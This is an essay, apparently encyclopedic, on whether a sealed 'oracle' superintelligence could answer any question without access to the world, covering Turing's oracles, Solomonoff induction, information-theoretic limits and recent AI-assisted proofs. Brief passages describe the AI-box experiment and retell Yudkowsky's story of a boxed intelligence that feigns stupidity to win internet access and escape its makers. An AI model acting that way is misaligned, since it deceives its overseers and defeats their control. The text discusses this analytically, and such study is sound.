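# The "question in a box" picture of superintelligence and what it assumes about access to the world

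## The picture of a sealed system that answers any question

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system with abilities far above those of people in nearly all domains. One way to imagine it is as a sealed box that takes in a question, gives the correct answer, and exchanges nothing else with the outside world. The box has no camera, internet connection or hands. It works only with the question and what its builders stored in it before they sealed it. "Question in a box" is a convenient name for this picture, not an established term. The established terms, "oracle" and "AI in a box", each mean something slightly different.

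The picture implies that a good enough thinker could answer any question without observation or experiment. If that is wrong, some of what people expect of superintelligence would depend on access to the world, however well the system reasoned.

Suppose that engineers seal a system on 1 January 2026, and that on 5 December 2026 a user puts five questions to it:

- Can you prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers?
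- In the hospital records for 1990 to 2020, which you hold, did any combination of drugs go together with unusually many deaths?
- What does a loaf of bread cost today at the shop on the corner?
- Who will win next year's election?
- Will your reply to this question be "no"?

The system may be as good a reasoner as anyone cares to suppose. The questions differ in what else a correct answer would take.

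### Closed inputs and closed outputs

The seal consists of two restrictions. *Closed inputs* means the system has no sensors, runs no searches, receives no live data and performs no experiments after it is sealed. *Closed outputs* means the system affects the world only through the answers it gives. Either restriction can hold without the other, which gives four kinds of system.

| | Closed outputs (answers only) | Open outputs (can act) |
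|---|---|---|
| **Closed inputs (stored data and the question)** | Sealed system: the question in a box | System that acts without observing |
| **Open inputs (live data)** | Oracle with live data | Agent with live data |

An oracle with live data can answer a question about the price of bread by reading it on the shop's website. An agent, which chooses actions, observes the results and acts again in pursuit of a goal, could phone the baker, negotiate and buy the loaf. A system that acts without observing could place the same order every morning without detecting whether any bread arrived. A garden sprinkler on a timer also works this way, so it waters the lawn even in the rain. The sealed system has only old prices to work from and can only print its answer.

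The system is never completely sealed in either direction. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, notes that a question-answering system is not causally isolated, since it has one channel for questions and another for answers. Questions can carry new information about the world, as when a user types "the loaf cost €1.40 yesterday". If the system remembered them, a long series of questions would slowly keep it informed about current events, so in the strict form of the picture the system is in the same state at the start of every question. Answers affect the world because people read them and act on them, which is why writers on AI safety have worried about oracles.

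### The oracle and the box

Alan Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* introduced the word "oracle" to the theory of computation in 1939. Turing had already described the machine that now bears his name, which follows a finite table of rules, and had shown that there are mathematical questions no such machine can answer. He now imagined adding an oracle to the machine, an unspecified means of solving one class of problems, which he called number-theoretic. A problem belongs to this class if it can be reduced to whether a certain simply computable function equals zero for infinitely many whole numbers. His examples included Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and he worked out the reduction for the latter.

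Turing's oracle machine follows its table of instructions until it reaches one special state. It then submits a formula to the oracle and moves to one of two further states, depending on whether the answer is yes or no. Turing did not explain how the oracle reached its answers, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". Soare (2008) gives the likely reason in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*: if the oracle were a machine, one could write its workings into the table of an ordinary machine, which would then need no oracle. Turing wrote only about a page on the idea and never returned to it. The logician Emil Post developed it in the 1940s.

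Turing's oracle resembles the question in a box in that its answers are always right and nobody asks where they come from, but its range is much narrower. Arbital, an online encyclopaedia with many entries on AI alignment, cautions that an oracle in this technical sense instantly computes a function or settles a decision problem, and does not answer questions in ordinary language. Mathematics alone determines every answer Turing's oracle could give, so it does not answer questions about things like bread or elections.

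AI writers call the system inside the box an oracle, but Soare uses the word for a source of data outside the computer. He compares Turing's ordinary machine to a computer with no input devices, whose data somebody has keyed in by hand. A laptop that consults the web is an oracle machine, and the web is its oracle. In one of his examples, a trader's computer must follow prices around the world minute by minute. The program stays fixed while the data change, and it works through a sequence of snapshots of outside conditions. Soare writes A<sub>t</sub> for the snapshot at time t. A sealed system has only the snapshot from the day it was sealed.

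Soare thinks little of the isolated machine, which he calls "simply a giant calculator", because entering all the information by keyboard would be too tedious. That objection is weaker now, since training a modern language model loads an enormous quantity of text without anyone typing it in. Training doesn't remove the trader's difficulty, however, because old prices don't include the next minute's.

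The philosopher Nick Bostrom was apparently the first to use "oracle" for a kind of AI, according to the EA Forum's *Oracle AI*. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines oracles at length as a way of making a powerful system safer, and its abstract defines an oracle AI as one "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two other types, the genie and the sovereign. Katja Grace's summary of those pages, *Superintelligence 15*, explains that a genie carries out a high-level command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own account. These definitions restrict what an oracle may do but not what it may observe, so an oracle can have closed inputs or a live feed from every newspaper on earth.

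The phrase "AI in a box" comes from a related discussion about confining an AI so that it cannot escape. Armstrong and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The AI-box experiment*, which they date to 2002. In that experiment, one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade another, by typed conversation alone, to let it out. Arbital notes that writers often assume oracles are boxed, and sometimes treat the study of oracles and boxed oracles as one subject. The "question in a box" picture combines an oracle's ability to answer questions with a box's confinement. It also assumes that no news from outside reaches the system and that its answer is always correct, neither of which is implied by "oracle" or "box".

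### What the box contains

A sealed system still has experience of the world, though at second hand. Today's language models learn from text, images and other records made by people and instruments, such as bread prices, telescope observations, trial results and vote counts. Each record is a trace of past contact with the world, so a model trained on them has had indirect access to the world on a vast scale, up to its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The picture therefore concerns a reasoner whose experience stopped on a particular day, rather than the old philosophical puzzle of what pure reason could discover with no experience at all.

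The builders may also store data in the box without training the model on it, such as the hospital records in the example. For simplicity, the example puts the knowledge cutoff on the day of sealing. With real models the two dates can differ, and the training data tends to have less about the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens.

The data contain only what people recorded, including their mistakes. If nobody measured a drug's side effects before 2026, the system lacks that measurement however many books it holds. But the data also support many conclusions that no one has drawn. Two related facts may have sat for decades in two journals with no readers in common, and a system that holds both can draw the inference. A sealed system can also use regularities in the data, for example to estimate this year's bread prices from thirty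 years of earlier ones. Whether an estimate counts as an answer depends on the question, but the picture, taken literally, is of a system that gives the correct answer, not the best available guess.

### Six assumptions

Six things must hold for a sealed system to return the correct answer. Here D is the stored data, q is the question, a is the true answer and r is the reply. The system succeeds when r = a and the asker can benefit.

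The system can give a true answer only if one exists. Some questions have none because their terms are vague ("Is this good bread?") or because they rest on a false premise. Questions about the future may also have none, since philosophers disagree over whether a statement about an undetermined event is true or false before it happens.

A sealed system can reliably answer a question only if its stored data D and the question q together determine the correct answer a. In symbols, a = f(D, q) for some function f. Suppose two possible worlds agree on everything in D and q but differ in a. The system cannot tell them apart, so no method of replying can be right in both except by luck.

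The computation has to be feasible. Even if the function f exists, a system with limited memory, energy and time may be unable to compute it. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but no computer could come close to searching every possible game. Logic, computational complexity and chaos all impose such limits.

Giving the answer must not change the fact being asked about. If it does, the answer is self-affecting. The correct answer a then depends on the system's reply r, so a correct reply must satisfy r = a(r), meaning that it is still true once the system has given it. Some questions have exactly one such reply, and some have none. "Will your reply be 'yes'?" has two, because "yes" and "no" would each be correct if given.

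The user has to ask the right question, because a system that only responds will not point out what the user has overlooked. This is hard enough that Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, once offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, in a contest posted on LessWrong.

Lastly, the asker must be able to understand the reply, check it and use it, and these are separate abilities. Arbital describes a system that reliably reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People could perhaps build it safely, and its answers would be true, but according to the entry there is no apparent way to use them to protect against a global catastrophe.

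A pocket calculator meets all six conditions for the sums that fit on its display. Bostrom counts calculators as narrow superintelligent oracles, according to *Superintelligence 15*. The question-in-a-box picture extends this to any question, and the five questions put to the example system show where that becomes difficult.

### Five kinds of question

The request for a proof tests whether the computation is feasible and whether the asker can use the result. On 1 January 2026 nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released one that he had made with the company's model Claude, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* now describes the problem as solved with AI. A system sealed in January would therefore have contained no proof, although one could be found. According to one of the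 early reports collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026), the work took months of repeated attempts under expert guidance, so it did not test a sealed system. But the ingredients were largely old. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, took a day to check the code with several proof checkers. Torres explains that their checks answered four questions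 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed the week before: whether the statement in Lean means the same as the hypothesis mathematicians know, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is the one announced, and whether any step succeeds only because of a bug in the core of Lean.

Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. Alpöge released no account in ordinary mathematical prose. He first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had inflated the figure as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as 60,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem today, which is enough for a user who wanted only a yes or a no, but a user who wanted to know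 why the hypothesis is true cannot yet learn that from the proof.

In the hospital example, the information is in the box by stipulation, but the asker must still pose the right question, and the computation must still be feasible. Someone who has never suspected the drugs will not ask about them, and a vaguer request ("Is there anything interesting in these records?") leaves the system to guess what the user would find interesting. The size of the search also depends on the wording. Among 1,000 drugs there are 499,500 pairs, which any laptop can go through, but about 8 trillion combinations of five and about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> combinations of ten. The question also needs a standard for "unusually many". If chance alone makes one harmless pair in a thousand look suspicious, a search of all the pairs will turn up about 500 false alarms. Once the system names a combination, a clerk can check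 the count, but the records may not be enough to determine whether the drugs caused the deaths.

The price of bread is a simple test of whether the stored data contain the answer, because the price is definite, the arithmetic is trivial, and anyone can understand the reply. Two possible histories of 2026 could be identical up to 1 January, when the stored data end, and then diverge because the wheat harvest fails or the shop changes hands in only one of them. The system would have the same data in both, but the price on 5 December would be different. It also cannot tell what day it is unless the user says so. It can estimate a good range from past prices and the usual rate of inflation. The user could include the missing fact in the question or check the reply at the shop, but in either case the user has made the observation and no longer needs the system.

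Asking the system who will win next year's election tests three assumptions. The first is that a definite answer already exists, which is doubtful because candidates may still withdraw and voters have not made up their minds. The second is that the stored data determine the answer. They may not, and they become more out of date as the vote approaches. Soare remarks that weather forecasts can improve as the day draws near and more information comes in. A forecaster outside the box can revise an election prediction in the same way, but the sealed system would give the same answer on the eve of the poll as in January. The third assumption is that giving the answer does not change the result. A trusted prediction of victory might keep the favourite's supporters at home or bring waverers over to the winning side. A system that could foresee the public's reaction might find a prediction that would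 still come true after publication, if there is one. Keeping the answer secret would also avoid this third difficulty, but not the other two.

The question "Will your reply to this question be 'no'?" tests only the assumption that answering a question does not change the fact it asks about. If the system replies "no", the correct answer was "yes", because its reply was "no". If it replies "yes", the correct answer was "no", because its reply was not "no". No reply therefore satisfies r = a(r), where a(r) is the correct answer when the reply is r. Silence, or "I can't say", avoids the error but still fails to give the correct answer, which in that case would have been "no". More data or computing power would not help. A second system that knew the first one well could easily answer the same question about it, because its reply would not change the first system's.

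Turing applied a similar argument to his own oracle machines. Suppose one of them could tell whether any given oracle machine prints 0s and 1s forever. It could then list all the machines that do, and we could use it to build another machine whose n-th digit is the opposite of the n-th digit printed by the n-th machine on the list. The new machine also prints forever, so it must be on the list, say in K-th place. Its K-th digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. So no oracle machine can tell which oracle machines print forever, even though its oracle settles every number-theoretic problem, including the Riemann hypothesis.

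## The case that reasoning alone goes very far

In the example of the hospital records, the box may hold an answer that nobody has worked out. On this view, much of what people do not know is like that. People draw only a small part of the conclusions their data support, so a much better reasoner could answer many more questions without new observations. In the earlier notation, the stored data D and the question q would often already determine the answer a, but nobody would yet be able to compute it.

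Human limits give some reason to think that reasoning alone could go very far. Nobody has time to read more than a small fraction of the scientific literature. People also differ enormously in how much they learn from the same books, even though their brains are similar in size and energy use. It would be odd if the most able people were already near the limit of what can be learned from those books.

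### The alien message

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the case through a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, a single star each second starts to become 256 times brighter or dimmer. Although the stars are spread across the galaxy, the light from these changes arrives in sync only at Earth. Astronomers record the changes as a string of bits.

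The first 32 bits nearly match the next 32, and after 16,384 bits the string roughly repeats itself. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, analysts lay the message out as a grid with 512 cells to a row and 32 bits to a cell. The stars stop signaling after 256 rows. The whole message takes about seven weeks to arrive and contains 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

After years of work, researchers have two remaining theories about the grid. It may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may be a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by a fixed rule. As a check, the researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows, let them form theories, and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

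Ten years after the first grid, a second one starts to arrive. Within 128 bits, the physicists can tell that it fits small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and does not fit any of the leading automaton theories. The third grid gives the first information about acceleration, which leads to a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as the physicists expect.

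Yudkowsky then reveals that the people in the story stand for an AI. The senders, who are slow and not very bright, are running humanity's universe as a simulation. Humanity pretends to be stupid, persuades them to grant internet access, reads their physics papers, and sends their laboratories orders for substances that assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for humanity and three days for the senders.

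The story is only an illustration, because its author decided that the message would contain enough information to recover the physics. It gives more support to the idea that intelligence can use data efficiently than to the idea that it can work in a sealed box. A civilisation of geniuses studied four million bits for ten years but could not choose between two theories until it received 128 more. By the end, humanity also has a source of live data and a way to act. A sealed system could still run the test with the hidden rows by setting aside part of its stored data and using it to check theories formed on the rest.

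### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky measures how far people fall short by comparing them with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Shorter programs start with more weight: a program ℓ bits long gets 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit of length halves it. The probability of seeing a string x is then

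M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>,

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out copies that differ only in unused bits at the end. To predict the next bit, the method compares the weight of the programs that go on to print 1 with the weight of those that print 0. Each new observation removes the programs that got it wrong.

An example with four programs shows how this works. Suppose that in some simple programming language "print 1 forever" takes 3 bits, "repeat 10" takes 4, "repeat 110" takes 5 and "repeat 1101" takes 6. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. The first row shows these weights as percentages, scaled to add up to 100. The data then arrive one bit at a time.

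| Data so far | 1 forever | Repeat 10 | Repeat 110 | Repeat 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| 11 | 73% | 0 | 18% | 9% |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 1101 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 11011 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 110110 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Three of the six bits do all the work. The others change nothing, because every program still in play predicted them. If someone sealed the box after the fifth bit, the last two programs would stay at 67% and 33% however long the system thought about them. (The full method would also keep a little weight on longer programs, such as one that prints 110110 and then only zeros.)

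The method is attractive mainly because its total error is limited. Suppose the data come from a program K bits long. That program starts with weight 2<sup>−K</sup> and never loses it, so the method gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2<sup>−K</sup>, however long the sequence grows. Each time the method gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability it gives the sequence so far at least halves, so this can happen at most K times. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the method makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, even in an endless stream. For data that involve chance, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about 0.35 × K.

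This limit is less useful for a sealed system because it assumes that the predictor learns the true value of each bit before predicting the next. A system that must predict the next million bits without seeing any of them gets no such correction. If it gives the most weight to the wrong program, it can keep making errors through all million bits.

No machine can carry out the method exactly, either. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x. Some run forever without printing anything more, and Turing's work implies that no general procedure can tell all of these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of M(x) will rise towards the true value, but there is no general way to tell how close the estimate is. Yudkowsky uses the method only as an upper bound. He grants that there is a limit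 to what one can learn from a given amount of data, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks people wrongly assume that the limit is near their own level.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In the most disputed passage of *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence connected to a webcam. He writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps one it considered less likely than Newton's mechanics. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

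titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a reply by a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, concedes a good deal. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly could reveal a solid object in three dimensions, because points near its centre shift more than points near its edge. A third frame could show that speeds change. After that, each new frame brings less.

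Three frames are one too few to test even a simple law of falling. If the apple is at heights h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>3</sub> at equal intervals, then h<sub>3</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>1</sub> gives its acceleration. But some constant acceleration will fit any three heights, so a fourth frame is needed to test whether the acceleration is constant.

Gravity between objects is much harder to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Over ten seconds each apple would move about a nanometre. (titotal's own figure is roughly a tenth of that, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) On video the two apples fall side by side, which looks like evidence that masses do not attract each other. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry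 Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram weight, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

Many other explanations fit the frames equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than the apple, and a method that favours short programs would start with something simpler. A program that includes general relativity must also describe the Earth, the apple, and the camera and its direction, whereas "things speed up downwards at a fixed rate" needs much less description. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from astronomical observations of a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse.

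At the end of the post, titotal admits that the pictures of the apple and the grass are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A system that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

How far Yudkowsky's claim holds depends on what it means to have a hypothesis. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory before seeing the first frame, so in that sense general relativity is always under consideration. The spaceship is even a clue, since Einstein started from the idea that gravity and steady acceleration feel the same inside a small closed room. But titotal's objections are decisive if the claim is that three frames would make the theory probable enough to rely on.

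These objections are weaker against a sealed system with a library, which would hold Cavendish's measurements, astronomers' records of Mercury and the eclipse photographs. Such stored data would also let the system skip steps in its reasoning. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to the apple passage, argues that a reasoner has to build its conclusions step by step and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from somewhere else.

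### Proofs

Mathematics suits the view best, because a proof needs no measurements. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. A wave can focus intensely for an instant, but according to the conjecture the focusing is much milder at most moments. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary differential equation, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026). Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension, and OpenAI had a version in Lean, the proof-checking language, one day later.

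The same announcement, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), included a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns how quickly the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow with their size. Yang notes that researchers had widely believed it and built hundreds of papers on it. The disproof supports the view well because experts had been wrong for years about a question that reasoning could settle.

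It is unclear what the model behind each proof could look up while it worked. A sealed system could have held the earlier human results, and neither question depends on later events, so sealing the system would not have ruled out the same discoveries. This does not show that it could have made them with reasonable resources without looking anything up.

Successes like these are also picked from a larger number of attempts. Earlier that month OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000, so it got results on roughly 9% of them, and OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. The average result took only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, but the model got no result on the other problems, although the axioms of mathematics presumably settle most of them.

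Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem has a better documented history. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every such operator maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of quantum mechanics, likewise maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that in 2013 two mathematicians announced that the answer was yes, but withdrew their paper after a gap came to light within days.

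The answer is no. In a five-page paper of 2 December 2026, Anthropic presented an operator with no such subspace. An internal Claude model had found the operator on 14 November. It is the limit of a series of simpler operators, each built on a larger finite-dimensional space than the last. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the Lean proof through three separate proof checkers and confirmed that the statement it proves is the Hilbert-space problem.

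On 5 November, nine days before it found the proof, this model read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October on a related, easier problem. OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks strictly apart, while Claude's linked copies of the same block by small disturbances. A system sealed off from outside information at the start of October would have lacked that hint. But the hint came from reasoning rather than measurement, so a sealed system could in principle have worked it out too. Reading it probably only saved the model time.

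### Calculations without the web

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, from theoretical physics. It collected 50 research calculations from specialists, and as far as the specialists knew, none had a publicly available answer. A world expert could typically do one in a day or less. Each AI agent attempted the set once with web search and once without, and both times it could write and run programs on a small virtual machine. The run without web search comes close to closed inputs, since a program running inside the box brings in no information from outside.

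| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With only one run per condition, differences this small could be due to chance. Such small differences are still striking, because many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from papers the agents did not have in front of them. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. In one problem, the agent had to take a published black-hole calculation for five-dimensional spacetime, rework it for four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically. A physicist who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day to do this.

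Another problem is to find the size of the disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. A wind tunnel experiment might measure them, but the expected method is to simulate the flow. A sealed system that knows both the laws and the set-up can sometimes calculate a result that others would get by experiment.

The problems favour a sealed system, however, because Chandra and colleagues asked for questions with a definite, checkable answer, and most need only known techniques. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so answers may have leaked. The one problem that no agent solved was to identify, from a curve alone, the equation that produced it. The problem's author already knew the equation. Chandra and colleagues also say that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems, which matters because somebody must ask the box the right question.

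Results vary more on a second set of problems. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the conditions of published theories and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without outside help, the models solved 19% to 74% of these problems. Four of the five completed more with tools, though conceptual errors persisted.

### A clock reading in public numbers

The clearest case of neglected data comes from cryptography. Much of the web's security relies on elliptic curves, equations that the US standards agency NIST adopted for digital signatures in 2000. Each curve came with a "seed", a 160-bit number from which anyone could recompute part of the equation. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected it had picked them to plant a secret weakness.

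Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the usual story that an NSA employee made the elliptic curve seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People searched for the sentence for years. According to Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026), an Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal Claude model without mentioning the story and had the answer in under half an hour.

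*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) explains how the model traced the origin of the seeds. The model guessed that they came from one of the random-number generators in common use in the 1990s, and wrote a program to look for signs of one. Some seeds consisted of 32-bit pieces that all began with a zero bit. By chance this would happen about once in 5,810 cases, but one standard generator always produces such pieces. The model then used a known algebraic technique to reconstruct that generator's internal state, and ran the generator backwards to its starting value, the time on a computer's clock.

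Valsorda wrote a separate program that confirmed the result (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed of P-256, the most widely used curve, is the 1,842nd candidate the generator produced after starting from the clock reading for 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

This is close to Solomonoff induction in practice, since a short program reproduces a long string of data. The clock reading takes 30 bits and the candidate number takes 11, so 41 bits and a well-known generator yield all 160 bits of the seed. There are only 2<sup>41</sup> such combinations, so the chance that any of them would match an arbitrary 160-bit number is below one in 10<sup>35</sup>.

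A sealed system with a computer inside could have done the same. The seeds had been public for 26 years, and the generator was even older. The only other information circulating was a false recollection, and the model may have done better without it.

Similar work has found flaws in other published designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The attack on HAWK halved the effective strength of its keys by exploiting a weakness that years of expert review had missed, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026). The information needed to find both attacks was public, but the computation cost about $100,000 for each.

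### Learning what people do not know

One objection concerns how language models learn. A system can learn what people know from human records, but a superintelligence would have to know things that people do not. According to this objection, it must therefore test its own ideas to find out which are right. AlphaZero, a program that surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, learned by playing against itself and seeing who won.

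AlphaZero needed no contact with the outside world to learn, because the rules of a game determine the winner. Mathematics works the same way. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that AI systems have become much better at translating ordinary proofs into code that a computer can check, so they can check their own work. A sealed system could invent thousands of arguments, discard those that fail and learn from the rest.

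The objection also fails to distinguish what people know from what their records contain. Nobody now working on the elliptic curves knew that the seeds came from a clock, but the evidence was in every copy of the standard. A system could look for drug combinations that seem dangerous in half of the hospital records, then check whether they also seem dangerous in the other half.

The objection holds where neither rules nor records can show that a guess is wrong. If no hospital has ever given two particular drugs together, a system may have an excellent theory of how they interact but no way to find out whether it is true. Some such questions have to wait for laboratory work.

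### Facts that leave no trace

Knowing the laws of nature would not remove this difficulty. The basic equations of physics are short, but they describe how things change from a given starting point, and the starting point is a separate fact. A system could know every law and still be unable to deduce that dogs exist, let alone the price of bread at a particular shop today.

The case is therefore strong for deduction and neglected data. The recent results make it hard to believe that people have come close to exhausting either. The case is weak for facts that have left no trace in the stored data, because better reasoning can't recover them.

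The seeds also show that it can be hard to tell whether a fact can be worked out from the available evidence. The generator produced roughly twice as many usable seeds as the standards published, and nobody knows why the others were left out. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug that gave the wrong result half the time, but none fitted well. The reason may still be recoverable from the published numbers, as the clock readings were, or it may have been lost with a program that somebody deleted in 1998.

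## The case that information and computation set the limit

If nothing in the box bears on why half of the usable seeds never appeared in the standards, no amount of thought will supply the reason. On the second view, many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence are also unanswerable, either because the stored data don't determine the answer or because working it out would take more computation than anyone could carry out. A better reasoner can get more out of the available data and computation, but only up to these limits.

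### The third sibling

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses a simple example to show that any set of data supports only so much inference. Someone mentions having three siblings and says that the first is male and the second is female, but leaves out the sex of the third. Even the most brilliant mind conceivable would have to guess it. The speaker's family photos would probably settle the question, but looking at them means getting more data.

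Information theory puts numbers on this. Let A be the unknown answer and D everything in the box, including the question. The *conditional entropy* of A given D is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains for a perfect reasoner who has D:

H(A | D) = −Σ<sub>d</sub> P(d) Σ<sub>a</sub> P(a | d) log<sub>2</sub> P(a | d).

Here d runs over the possible contents of the box and a over the possible answers. The posterior probability P(a | d) is the probability of answer a given contents d. Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is zero when the contents always determine the answer. For the third sibling, it is one bit, or very slightly less if the system has the information that more boys than girls are born.

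Accuracy has a limit of the same sort. Whatever the box contains, a system can do no better than give the most probable answer, and it will be right with that answer's probability. The average over all possible contents is

best accuracy = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(d) max<sub>a</sub> P(a | d).

Suppose a user asks about the third child in many families, and in 40% of cases the box holds a photo that shows the answer. In the rest, the system must guess between two equally likely answers. The best possible accuracy is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%, and the conditional entropy is 0.6 bits. Having read every book in the world would not improve the system's accuracy unless one of the books contained information about these families.

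Two questions can have the same best accuracy and very different entropies. If one answer has a probability of 50% and the rest is spread evenly over 1,024 others, the best accuracy is 50%, the same as for a fair coin flip. But the entropy is six bits, compared with one bit for the coin, because if the most likely answer is wrong, the 1,024 others are all equally likely.

### Why thinking longer adds no information

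A system might seem able to make up for missing data by thinking harder. A theorem called the data-processing inequality rules this out. Write I(A; D) for the information that D carries about A, which is the amount by which knowing D reduces the entropy of A. If R is the system's reply, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; D).

The system computes R from D, perhaps also using random numbers unrelated to A. Someone who already has D therefore learns nothing more about A by seeing R, so D and R together carry no more information about A than D does alone. R alone cannot carry more than the two together, so it cannot carry more than D.

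Thinking can still be useful under the theorem. The published seeds for the elliptic curves already contained the clock reading of 1997, but nobody could read it until the model did the calculation. Similarly, once the axioms settle a mathematical statement, its conditional entropy given those axioms is zero, even if mathematicians take another century to find the proof, because entropy measures only the uncertainty that a perfect reasoner would still have.

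Uncertainty is *reducible*, or epistemic, if more data or better reasoning would remove it. The sex of the third sibling is reducible in this sense, since one phone call would settle it. Uncertainty is *irreducible*, or aleatoric, if no obtainable data or reasoning would remove it, as with the result of a fair lottery before the draw. A Powerball ticket has about one chance in 292 million of winning the jackpot, so the winning numbers carry about 28 bits of information, none of which are in the box. A sealed system cannot make the phone call either, so the distinction makes little difference to it.

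A defender of pure reasoning can fairly answer that the sibling example works only because it assumes there is no other evidence. A real box might hold birth notices, school photographs and the speaker's old letters. The formula for the best possible accuracy is exact, but for most real questions nobody knows the probabilities it requires, and people have often underestimated how much they could learn from their data.

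### Errors that double

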